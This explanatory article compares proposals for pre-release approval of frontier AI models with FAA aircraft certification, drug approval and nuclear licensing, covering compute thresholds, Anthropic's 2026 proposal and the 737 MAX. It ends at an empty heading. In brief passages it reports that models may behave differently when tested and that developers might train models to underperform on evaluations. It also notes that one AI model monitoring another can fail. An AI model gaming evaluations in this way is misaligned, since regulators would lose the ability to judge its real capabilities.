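# FAA-Style Pre-Release Regulation of Advanced AI Models: What the Proposals Would Require

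## What a pre-release regulator for AI would be

Pre-release regulation of AI is a proposed form of government oversight in which an outside body would test the most capable AI models for safety, and an agency or a court could keep a dangerous one off the market. Supporters usually point to aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft design before it carries passengers. Most of the proposals are American, and some come from companies that the rules would apply to.

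In the simplest version, a company finishes a model and gives it to an outside body, which tests whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether its operators can keep it under control. The testers report their findings, and someone with legal authority can block the release. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, called for this kind of legal authority in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and described it as going beyond both existing law and the proposals then before Congress.

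### Terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, narrowed the term to highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. They chose the word "could" because many of their proposed rules would apply before anyone knows what a model can do. Their definition excludes narrow systems, such as a program that only searches for toxic molecules, which they thought more targeted laws would suit better.

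A rule of this kind has to identify the models it covers before testing, so proposals often rely on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP (ten trillion trillion operations) to train, provided that their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Compute is a rough guide to danger because better data and algorithms can produce an equally capable model with less of it. Anthropic expects that a threshold based on capabilities may have to replace the compute threshold.

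Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's *weights*, which can be stored as a single computer file. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed scheme for approving AI models, explains that anyone who obtains this file is in the same position as if they had trained the model, without spending hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the file, so anyone can run the model and nobody can recall it. Weights can also leak. After Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted them on several websites within a week.

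*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. This makes it unclear when a pre-release rule should apply, because an unreleased model may already be doing consequential work or be vulnerable to theft.

### Six kinds of rule

People use "regulating AI models" to mean several quite different arrangements. Suppose a company's own tests show that its new model can give a beginner real help with making a dangerous pathogen, but the company believes its safeguards will block requests for that help.

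A *disclosure* rule requires the company to publish the result, usually in a document called a system card, and its general plan for handling such risks. The company can then release the model the same day. Scientists and customers learn about the danger, and the government may punish a false statement, but it has no say in the release.

Under *registration*, the company tells a government body that the model exists and files information about it. The agency may learn things the public does not, but it gains no power over the release. A registration duty can also end up covering no models. A 2023 federal executive order required reports on models above a compute threshold, and in 2024, according to *Certified Safe*, no existing model had crossed it.

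In an *audit*, an independent evaluator tests the model or reviews the developer's own tests. In Anthropic's framework, the evaluator would read the unredacted version of the company's risk report, get access to its most capable models, and publish a review saying whether it disagrees with the company's main claims. If the evaluator called the safeguards weak, the company would be embarrassed, but its product would remain lawful unless another rule attached a consequence to the finding. Anderljung and colleagues warned that rushed audits can create false assurance.

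*Licensing a company* means that a developer needs permission to be in the business, as a bank does. The framework that Senator Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley released in September 2023 comes closest to this. Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models would register with an independent oversight body, and to hold a licence they would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The imaginary company would have to run its pathogen tests to keep its licence. The framework does not require the body to rule on each model, however, so the company might release this one before anyone outside had judged it. If the body later withdrew the licence over poor practices, the sanction would apply to the whole business.

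*Approving a model*, or prior approval, attaches the permission to the product instead, and the company may not release the model until it has that permission. *Certified Safe* works this out in stages borrowed from the FAA:

- Before training, the company applies for authorisation, giving the model's details, a timetable, estimates of how its capabilities will grow, and proof of agreed safety and security measures.
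- During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator draws up a list of requirements and the company plans a set of experiments to meet each one.
- After training, the company carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results against the list. If they satisfy it, the regulator issues a card that states the conditions of lawful deployment.

The pathogen result would hold the model at the last stage until the company had shown that its safeguards worked.

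Under a *power to block*, the company can release the model unless an authority or a court stops it. The agency would have to notice the pathogen result, decide that the safeguards fall short, and either order the company to hold the model back or sue to make it do so. The agency could also act after release, which makes sense for a model that runs on the company's own servers but very little once the weights are public.

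Headlines will call both prior approval and a power to block "approval", but the two differ when the agency does nothing. If the agency is idle or understaffed, a model stays off the market under prior approval but can be released under a power to block. American drug law once combined elements of both. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing an industrial poison killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But it gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to refuse, and did not extend the period to 180 days until 1962, after the thalidomide disaster.

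Either kind of rule can also take effect before release. Anderljung and colleagues distinguished a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one, and said that a deployment licence might not be enough because a model could be stolen or deployed internally. They cited a precedent from aviation, where an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it.

### From a licensing agency to disclosure laws, 2023–2025

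The present debate goes back to a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a US or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards", as quoted by Cheddar. Senator Dick Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, asked for a cabinet-level organisation, while Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted regulation at the point where "technology meets society", which suggests rules for particular uses rather than for models.

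Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues published the most detailed early account of the idea. The group included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that might need licenses under such a system. They argued that three features set frontier models apart: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and capabilities spread quickly. They proposed developing safety standards, giving regulators a view into development, and creating a way to enforce the standards, with licensing as the strictest option.

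They did not recommend licensing the models of 2023. They thought licences were warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where the evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They warned that acting too soon could lock in the wrong requirements, and that an agency without enough expertise could be captured by the firms it regulated. They also pointed out that no robust set of tests for dangerous capabilities yet existed, which is a serious gap in a scheme where test results decide whether a model gets a licence.

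Congress did not enact the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risks, in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) described this testimony as very different from his earlier testimony.

The laws that did pass were about disclosure. California passed SB 53 and New York passed the RAISE Act, followed by Illinois with SB 315 in early 2026. Anthropic supported all three. According to Anthropic, the California and New York laws require frontier developers to publish a safety framework, system cards and summaries of their test results. The company also wanted a federal law centred on the same published framework and system cards, without locking in technical approaches likely to become outdated.

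### The change of June 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of 10 June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave up that preference for disclosure and explained the reasons for it. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, his company expected AI to become capable of helping with biological weapons or of acting dangerously on its own, but did not know what form the risks would take or how best to test for and reduce them. A law written then could easily have produced busywork while missing the real hazards.

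He had evidence for this from Anthropic's own voluntary rules. When a company fixes a list of safety requirements for future models, he wrote, items that matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks turn out to be missing from the list. Laws are much harder to rewrite than a company's own policy, which is why he had mixed feelings about SB 1047. He wanted disclosure first, so that the public and scientists could see which risks were real and lawmakers could then aim binding rules at those.

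Amodei's account slightly simplifies the record. *Certified Safe*, citing a 2023 Senate document, listed him among the public supporters of approval regulation. The two are consistent if he favoured approval in principle but thought it premature, and he does write that Anthropic "ultimately" settled on transparency.

Amodei says he changed his mind because of evidence, above all from Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model. Anthropic says the model discovered thousands of high-severity software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Such flaws are useful to whoever finds them first, so the same model could help repair hospitals' computer systems or attack them. This convinced Amodei that frontier models had become dangerous enough to need binding rules, and he wrote that it was "time to go beyond transparency".

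He compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, essential products that can kill many people if badly designed or operated, and named the FAA as the agency to copy. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release. He welcomed the Trump administration's recent executive order as an incremental step in that direction and asked for more. He declined to go further for now, although he thought AI might one day be more like nuclear material than an aeroplane.

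Mythos Preview supports the case for binding rules on only one of the four risks, cyberattack, where the evidence is strong if Anthropic's figures are right. Amodei wrote only that the risk from biological weapons "may soon follow" and that the risk of models acting outside human control might not be far behind. He had earlier argued that binding rules should wait until a risk has a definite shape. By that standard, the case for cyber rules was ready in June 2026, while the case for rules on the other risks relied more on forecasts. The worry about useless requirements also remains. To address it, Anthropic proposes that an agency review at least once a year which developers the rules cover, and keep the guidance up to date.

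Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It supplied the main evidence, wrote the proposal, and would be among the companies covered. Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, expected critics to accuse the company of seeking strict rules to lock in its own position, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The Decoder, in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, noted that Anthropic had filed a draft for a stock-market listing earlier that month and released Claude Fable 5, the first public model in the Mythos class, the same week as the essay. None of this makes the argument wrong, but it is a good reason to have someone else confirm the test results.

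The framework that Anthropic published alongside the essay is also milder than the comparison with the FAA suggests. Anthropic recommends disclosure, regular independent evaluation, and penalties for breaking those rules. The framework says there should ultimately be some way to block or deter dangerous deployments, but it describes the means as "possible approaches" and suggests that policymakers could begin with a lighter version. It does not require a developer to wait for permission, whereas an aircraft manufacturer may not sell an aeroplane until the FAA has approved the design.

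## How aircraft are certified, and how far the comparison holds

According to the FAA, certifying a new aircraft type takes between five and nine years, and certifying a major change to an existing type usually takes three to five. The agency approves the design near the end of this process and keeps its authority over the aircraft for as long as anyone flies it. It has more than 1,300 engineers, scientists, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists to certify aircraft and oversee those already in service.

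### From application to type certificate

A manufacturer starts by briefing the FAA on the aircraft it wants to build and applying for a *type certificate*, the approval of the design. The FAA then decides which rules the design has to meet, well before the official tests. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) calls these rules the "certification basis".

Existing rules often do not fit new designs. If a manufacturer replaces the mechanical linkage to the rudder with a computer, for example, the FAA can write *special conditions*, which are rules for one unusual design, or accept a different safety feature that protects passengers equally well. It has relied on such decisions for new flight-control technology. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) explains that the general safety criteria dated from 1970, when aircraft systems were much less integrated.

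Next, the manufacturer writes a plan for each rule, stating whether it will show compliance by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The FAA has to agree that the method is sound before there are results, so the manufacturer cannot easily switch to a more convenient method after a disappointing test.

The manufacturer then supplies its engineering data and safety analyses, and the FAA inspects the prototypes to check that they match the design. Under rules published by the FAA (2012), certification flight tests cannot begin until the manufacturer has shown that the structure complies, finished the necessary ground tests and handed in a signed report of its own test flights. The FAA authorises and oversees the certification flights, and the manufacturer must correct any faults they reveal.

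At the end of the certification process, the manufacturer signs a statement that it has complied with the rules. Under FAA regulations, an applicant who meets the conditions is "entitled to a type certificate". One condition is that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe, which leaves the agency some room for judgement. But the agency cannot refuse to certify an airliner because it dislikes the company or thinks no more airliners are needed. An AI developer could have a similar right only if someone first wrote down what a safe model has to do.

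### Factories, individual aircraft and accidents

The type certificate covers only the design. To build the aircraft in quantity, the manufacturer also needs a production certificate. Before granting one, the FAA audits the manufacturer's factory, quality controls and oversight of suppliers. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate. The FAA's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* define this kind of approval as a document certifying that the aircraft conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. A well-designed aircraft can therefore be refused a certificate because of an assembly error, such as missing bolts.

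An airline that flies the aircraft must also hold an operating certificate, and its pilots need licences, with a further qualification for each type of large aircraft they fly. Before a new type enters service, the FAA evaluates what maintenance it will need and whether it suits its planned operations.

If a danger appears later, the FAA can issue an *airworthiness directive*, a binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying the aircraft. One directive listed in Justia's *Federal Aviation Administration September 2024* (2024) followed a report of a broken part in the mechanism that moves a glider's elevator. It applied to certain gliders of one model and all gliders of twelve other models.

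A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. It did not approve the aircraft, so it has no past decision to defend. But it can only recommend changes, and the FAA may take a long time to act on them. In 1999 the NTSB recommended requiring manufacturers to show that an airliner could land safely after a flight control jammed in any position, unless such a jam was extremely improbable. The FAA addressed that recommendation in an August 2024 rule. Working groups had studied related questions since the 1990s, and European regulators had adopted several of the resulting standards between 2003 and 2020.

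### The one-in-a-billion standard

A large aircraft contains many parts that will sometimes fail. The main rule on its systems, section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, therefore limits how often a failure may happen according to how much harm it would do. The guidance on that rule, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives these limits:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average probability per flight hour |
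|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly with injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | About 1 in 1 billion |

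A second condition for catastrophic failures is that no single failure may cause one, even if the manufacturer calculates that it would almost never happen. The FAA makes exceptions only in narrow cases, such as when a failure is physically implausible. Designers therefore add backups, so that a catastrophe normally requires at least two failures. Say a backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hidden fault, and the main system fails once in a million flight hours. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one in a billion per flight hour.

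The one-in-a-billion figure came from rough guesses made during the Concorde programme of the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one per ten million hours for all such faults together. Adding up every possible hazard was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic ones and gave each an equal share of the limit, 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 guidance and has kept the numbers because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service.

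A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to fly a billion hours. The FAA does not treat the figure as a forecast of accidents. A good calculation does not satisfy the rule if experience suggests the failure can happen.

The FAA has no usable probability estimate for some dangers. It considers the probability of a crew error infeasible to calculate, so specialists judge whether pilots would notice a problem and could reasonably deal with it in time. For certain evacuation equipment, the FAA could not define suitable scenarios for a calculation, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. An AI regulator that cannot estimate the probability of a disaster can still require specific safeguards against it.

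### Why testing is not enough

No manufacturer could show a failure rate this low by testing alone. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which would run for about ten billion hours on average before it failed. Engineers testing ten copies at once could expect to wait 114,155 years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they could still expect to wait 114 years. The FAA's hourly limit is ten times less strict than this example, but a test of ten copies at that limit would still take more than 11,000 years on average to produce a failure.

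Finding and fixing bugs during testing does not help much. Butler and Finelli used the failure rates measured as programmers removed the first six bugs from an experimental program to predict how it would improve. They predicted that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Manufacturers therefore combine tests with analysis of the design. One method is the fault tree, in which an engineer starts with a disaster, such as losing control of the rudder, and works backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Tests and service records show how often a pump or a valve fails, and the engineer combines those rates to estimate how likely the disaster is. The FAA also expects manufacturers to look for anything that could disable the main system and its backup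 together, such as a burst pipe next to both. Otherwise, multiplying the separate failure rates could make the disaster seem far less likely than it is.

Software needs another method because it does not wear out. Butler and Finelli write that its faults are present from the start and appear when an input exposes them. The FAA accepts that complex systems may be impossible to test exhaustively, and lets their manufacturers rely on a disciplined development process to reduce errors.

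The usual standard for that process is DO-178C, which aviation regulators and industry wrote together. It sorts software into five levels according to the worst harm a malfunction could do. Level A software, which could cause a catastrophe, has 71 objectives, and someone independent of the development work must check 30 of them. Level D software, whose failure would have only minor effects, has 26 objectives, and software with no effect on safety has none.

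Much of the work is connecting documents to code. Developers must link each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check that code. They must also link each line of code back to a requirement, because a line without one might do something nobody asked for. Level A tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the software allows reverse thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, the tests must vary each of those two conditions separately.

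Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructed the argument behind DO-178C and found that it supports the claim that software meets its requirements, but not the broader claim that the software is safe. The requirements and the software level come from a separate safety assessment. If that assessment misses a hazard, a company can follow DO-178C perfectly and still correctly implement a dangerous requirement.

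Holloway and Graydon also found that the reasons for many of the objectives were hard to recover. The committee that wrote DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but disagreed about why. So even this mature standard depends partly on professional judgement that nobody has fully written down.

### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

Federal law allows the FAA to authorise qualified people and organisations to make some findings on its behalf, and at a large manufacturer these are often the company's own employees. The FAA has delegated work in this way since the 1920s. It maintains that it has never let companies certify their own aircraft and that it stays directly involved when a feature is new.

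The Boeing 737 MAX was the hardest test of that system. Boeing applied for approval in January 2012. Because the MAX was a modified version of an older 737, the FAA approved it in March 2017 by amending the existing type certificate. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep nose-up angles. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without pilot input.

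During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail much further. The FAA had delegated approval of the safety assessment covering MCAS to authorised Boeing staff. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. The ban on single failures applies to catastrophic conditions, not major ones, so the rating allowed Boeing to design MCAS to act on a reading from one sensor.

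The FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not know how powerful MCAS had become. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials about the change. The officials' published training report left out MCAS, and many pilots had never heard of it. Other parts of the agency knew more. According to the FAA, its scientists, engineers and test pilots had taken part in flight tests that included MCAS.

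On 29 October 2018 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. The FAA issued an airworthiness directive on how crews should respond to such a fault, but it let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The two crashes killed 346 people. China and the European Union stopped MAX flights before the FAA did on 13 March, and American airlines could not carry passengers on the aircraft again until the FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020.

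Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and the agency has more control over which company employees may act on its behalf. The law also addressed the assumption about pilots. To carry out one of its provisions, the FAA revised its guidance on section 25.1309 in 2024 to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them.

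Another problem was pressure on the Boeing employees who do the FAA's work. Since September 2022 the FAA has required companies with delegated authority to investigate and report every allegation of interference with these employees, who may also speak to the agency directly. The 2020 law created a panel of 24 experts to examine Boeing's safety culture, and in February 2024 the panel made 53 recommendations to Boeing and the FAA. In January 2024, a door plug covering an unused exit had blown off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The investigation found that workers had not reinstalled its bolts, a production failure that a sound type certificate could not have prevented.

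The FAA reduced Boeing's delegated authority but did not abolish it. The agency took over issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2019 and for new 787s in 2022. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's general authorisation for three years. From the end of September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of those certificates again, in alternating weeks with the FAA. In April 2026 the FAA still described certification as a process that manufacturers and the agency share.

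The FAA had formal power over the MAX the whole time, but it approved the aircraft because it did not fully understand what it was approving. The case shows that an outside check is weak when the company controls what the checker learns, a problem that private evaluators of AI models would share. Delegation does not always fail, though, since the same system produced many safe aircraft.

### Which parts have a counterpart in AI

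An AI model may be easier to recall than an aircraft if it runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw it from all users within hours, without sending mechanics around the world. Published or stolen weights cannot be recalled, whereas an aviation regulator can ground an aircraft against its owner's wishes because airports and air traffic controllers can see it.

AI models also have a partial counterpart to an aircraft's fixed design. Each aircraft needs its own certificate because two aircraft of the same type differ slightly, but copies of a model's weights are identical. A regulator could therefore test one copy and know that the public would use the same model. However, the product the public uses also includes instructions, safety filters and connections to other software, which the developer can change overnight. A model that could only answer questions during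 its tests might later be able to run commands on a company's network.

When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, the FAA expects it at least to assess how the change affects the existing safety analysis. The assessment may result in a short statement that the old analysis still applies, or in a new plan for showing compliance. AI regulators could copy this procedure, but they would need to know which changes have only small effects. Aerospace engineers can often trace a new valve's effects through the system, whereas a little extra training can change a model's behaviour in ways its developer did not intend.

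The comparison is weaker when it comes to bounded use. An airliner comes with a flight manual that sets limits on speed, weight and other conditions, and trained pilots fly it on planned routes. People use a general-purpose model to write poems, diagnose illnesses and find holes in software, often without training, and the developer cannot list all the uses in advance. Amodei deals with this by limiting the government's power to four risks. That makes the task manageable, but approval would then certify much less than a type certificate does, because a model could pass all four tests and still give terrible medical advice.

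AI also has a thinner accident record than aviation. Aviation regulators know roughly how many hours aircraft fly, how many crash and, usually, why. The FAA wrote its 2024 rule partly because accidents and incidents had revealed hidden failures that the old rules allowed. No comparable series of accidents exists for the worst dangers attributed to AI, such as a pathogen designed with a model's help. Amodei would require developers to report safety incidents in his four risk areas promptly, which would help with lesser events. His proposed measures do not include an independent investigator like the NTSB, so the public would still depend heavily on the company's account of what went wrong.

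The biggest gap is in how well failure is understood. An engineer can explain why a metal part cracks and estimate how long it will last, while a model's developer trains billions of numbers and then studies how the result behaves. The individual numbers don't correspond to requirements, so the tracing that DO-178C requires can't be done. A fault tree would not help much either, because nobody has a list of the model's parts with a failure rate for each.

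Backups are also less reliable against design mistakes. Butler and Finelli examined having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the majority could outvote a version that made an error. The reliability calculation holds only if the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli found no sound basis for assuming that at very low failure rates. A developer that uses one AI model to monitor another has the same difficulty, especially if both learned from similar data.

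Misuse also makes the comparison harder, because the probabilities in section 25.1309 describe failures that happen by chance. Someone who wants help with a weapon will keep rewording the request until the safeguards fail, and may then tell others which wording worked. A filter that fails once in a million ordinary conversations could fail every time for that person, so an average failure rate per hour of use would be a poor measure of the risk from misuse.

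### Aviation before its science was mature

Supporters of AI certification can reply that aircraft certification began before engineers had a complete theory of failure. The US government started certifying aircraft in 1927, more than forty years before it adopted the 1970 safety criteria and more than fifty before the FAA's one-in-a-billion guidance. Even after that start, approved aircraft sometimes failed in unexpected ways. Britain approved the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, but two broke up in flight in 1954 because engineers had underestimated metal fatigue in a pressurised cabin.

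The FAA certifies designs that include things it cannot calculate, which suggests that a regulator need not fully understand a technology before approving any of it. Where data on a novel system are missing, the FAA advises adding safety margin and lets manufacturers collect evidence in service that may justify reducing the margin later. A regulator could similarly limit who may use a new AI model at first and widen access as evidence accumulates.

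But people learned to make aviation safer largely from crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people and left wreckage to examine. Learning this way may be tolerable for some AI harms, such as cyberattacks that investigators can trace and defenders can repair, but it would be a terrible way to learn about engineered pandemics. Early aircraft certificates also gave less assurance than modern ones do. If governments begin certifying AI models now, a certificate will mean that a model has passed the best available checks, and officials should not suggest that it gives as much assurance as a modern airliner's certificate.

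### Where drug and nuclear regulation fit better

Drug approval suits AI better than aircraft certification in one important respect, because the regulator can approve a medicine without knowing exactly how it works. The company tests the medicine on small groups of people, then larger ones, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges the results for a particular use. This resembles testing a trained model and releasing it in stages. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell describe approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They warn that a simple copy would fit frontier AI badly, because the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, risks can spread from one place to another, and many different parties develop and use a model. They expect better testing methods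 and experience with other forms of AI regulation to solve some of these problems. AI tests also have a weakness that drug trials lack, because a model may behave differently when it is being tested.

Nuclear licensing is the better comparison when the danger starts before anyone sells a product. An aircraft on the factory floor threatens few people, but nuclear material can be stolen or cause an accident before a plant has produced any electricity. Regulators therefore license both possession of the material and operation of the plant, and they require guards as well as sound engineering. Rules for stored model weights and internal deployment would likewise address dangers that arise before release. Amodei reserves the nuclear comparison for later systems, but a stolen model could be a serious problem well before then.

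Nuclear engineers also require less reliability from some software than aircraft engineers do. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives the example of the computer system that protects the Sizewell B reactor in Britain. It was required to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times it had to act, compared with one failure in a billion flight hours for aircraft flight control. About 3,000 realistic tests without a failure would support the reactor figure with 95% confidence. That modest figure was acceptable partly because the reactor had a second protection system that did not depend on the same computers. An AI developer could likewise assume that its model will sometimes misbehave and put barriers around it that do not rely on the model behaving well. But those barriers would have to remain in place after release, which the developer cannot ensure once it has published the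 weights.

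## Which models and which uses would need clearance

*Clearance* is any decision, whatever its legal form, by a regulator or authorised body that a company may release a model. A law that requires clearance has to define which models need it and what a company may not do with them before getting it. Several 2026 proposals identify models by the amount of computing used to train them, which is fairly easy to measure but a poor guide to what a model can do. Defining "release" is harder, because a model can do a lot of work and cause some harm before the public can use it.

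### Size thresholds

Anthropic's framework combines a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP with a test of the developer's revenue or research spending. The financial test exempts universities and small firms.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, sets the compute threshold ten times higher. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). The bill text from Trahan's office defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and it treats a company as a developer as soon as it starts such a training run. The bill mainly requires publication, incident reporting and outside verification, but a clearance law could use the same definitions. California's SB 53, in the version on Counsel Stack, also uses 10²⁶ operations.

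Two other proposals have no published numerical threshold. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) described a draft that would apply to models with "the most advanced capabilities", though the negotiators had not released a text. In July, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body to vet models before release. TechCentral reported that his rules would apply to any frontier-class model, open or closed, from any country.

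| Proposal or law | Models | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than $500 million in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion in AI research spending |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | More duties for larger developers |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, counting later training | More duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Senate draft | The most advanced capabilities | No published test; Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI |
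| Hassabis's proposal | Any frontier-class model | Start-ups and academic systems exempt |

The proposals' financial tests differ in whether a developer must meet both a revenue and a spending threshold. Under Anthropic's test, either is enough. A summary of the FRONTIER Act from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes a "large" tier for developers with more than $50 million in revenue plus at least $1 billion in qualifying spending, and a "very large" tier at $5 billion plus $10 billion. A research lab that spent $2 billion a year and sold nothing would meet Anthropic's test but not a test that requires both, although its model could be just as dangerous.

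### A worked example

A developer can estimate training compute before training begins. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a simple formula:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and only those *active* parameters count. For a model with 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the result is:

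6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Anthropic's threshold covers this model if the developer also meets the financial test. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 do not cover it, because their threshold is more than five times the model's compute.

If better data and algorithms cut the compute needed for the same capability by a factor of three each year, another developer could match the model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year and 2 × 10²⁴ after two. The compute needed would fall below Anthropic's threshold after about six and a half months. The newer model would be equally useful to an attacker, but a company that trained nothing larger would not need clearance for it.

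At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about 25 months, so Anthropic's lower threshold would cover a given capability for about two years longer than the bill's. But it would also cover more models that pose little danger, which is a drawback if an agency has to examine each one.

Even the higher threshold may soon cover many models. JD Supra cites a projection of around 30 models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030. Many of the 200 will probably be ordinary by then. A fixed threshold can therefore cover outdated models that took a lot of compute while missing efficient new ones.

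Someone therefore has to be able to change the thresholds. Restrepo reports that the Commerce Department could adjust the FRONTIER Act's thresholds by rule. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a 2025 bill that also used 10²⁶ would have let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but only Congress could have put it into effect, by joint resolution. That requirement would stop an agency from extending its own powers, but each update would have to wait for Congress to act, while the compute needed for a dangerous model might be falling threefold a year.

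### Capability thresholds

Defining the covered models by what they can do is circular. The definition is supposed to determine which models to test, but an agency cannot know that a model can help someone make a pathogen until somebody has tested it.

One way around this is to test in two stages. Every developer above a low compute threshold, say 10²⁴ FLOP, could run a short set of standard tests, and only models that score highly would go on to a full examination. The low threshold would cover the efficient model in the example above. More companies would have to test their models, but most would have to do very little. The short tests could still miss a capability, because a user with better tools or more patience may get more out of a model than the testers did.

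Another option is to compare a model with its predecessors. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer must publish a new system card when a model is "materially more capable" in any of the four listed risks than any covered model it has deployed before. The developer still has to test the model, but the agency doesn't have to define dangerous capability in the abstract. But because the comparison is with the developer's own models, a newcomer's first model has no predecessor, and a company that released ten small improvements might claim that none was material.

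In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests using a single measure of capability. It mentions the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and recommends including some private tests that developers cannot train for. An index would make companies easier to compare, but it could hide the danger of a model that is mediocre overall and excellent at biology. The group's proposal to focus the index on risky capabilities would help with this.

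A capability threshold also gives companies a reason to make their models seem less capable than they are. The AI Futures Project warns that a developer might train a model to underperform on the relevant tests. It thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and by using automated auditors to search the company's research for signs of such training. These methods require far more access than a regulator needs to check a compute figure.

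The capability that triggers regulation can be even harder to define. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes the target as AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities. Models already exceed most people at some tasks and fail at others, so a court would need to know which capabilities count and which people to compare the models with.

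A compute threshold is still useful as a first filter because a company can tell before it spends any money that it will need to talk to the regulator. A capability test can then bring in smaller models that turn out to be dangerous and exempt larger ones that turn out not to be.

### When a model counts as released

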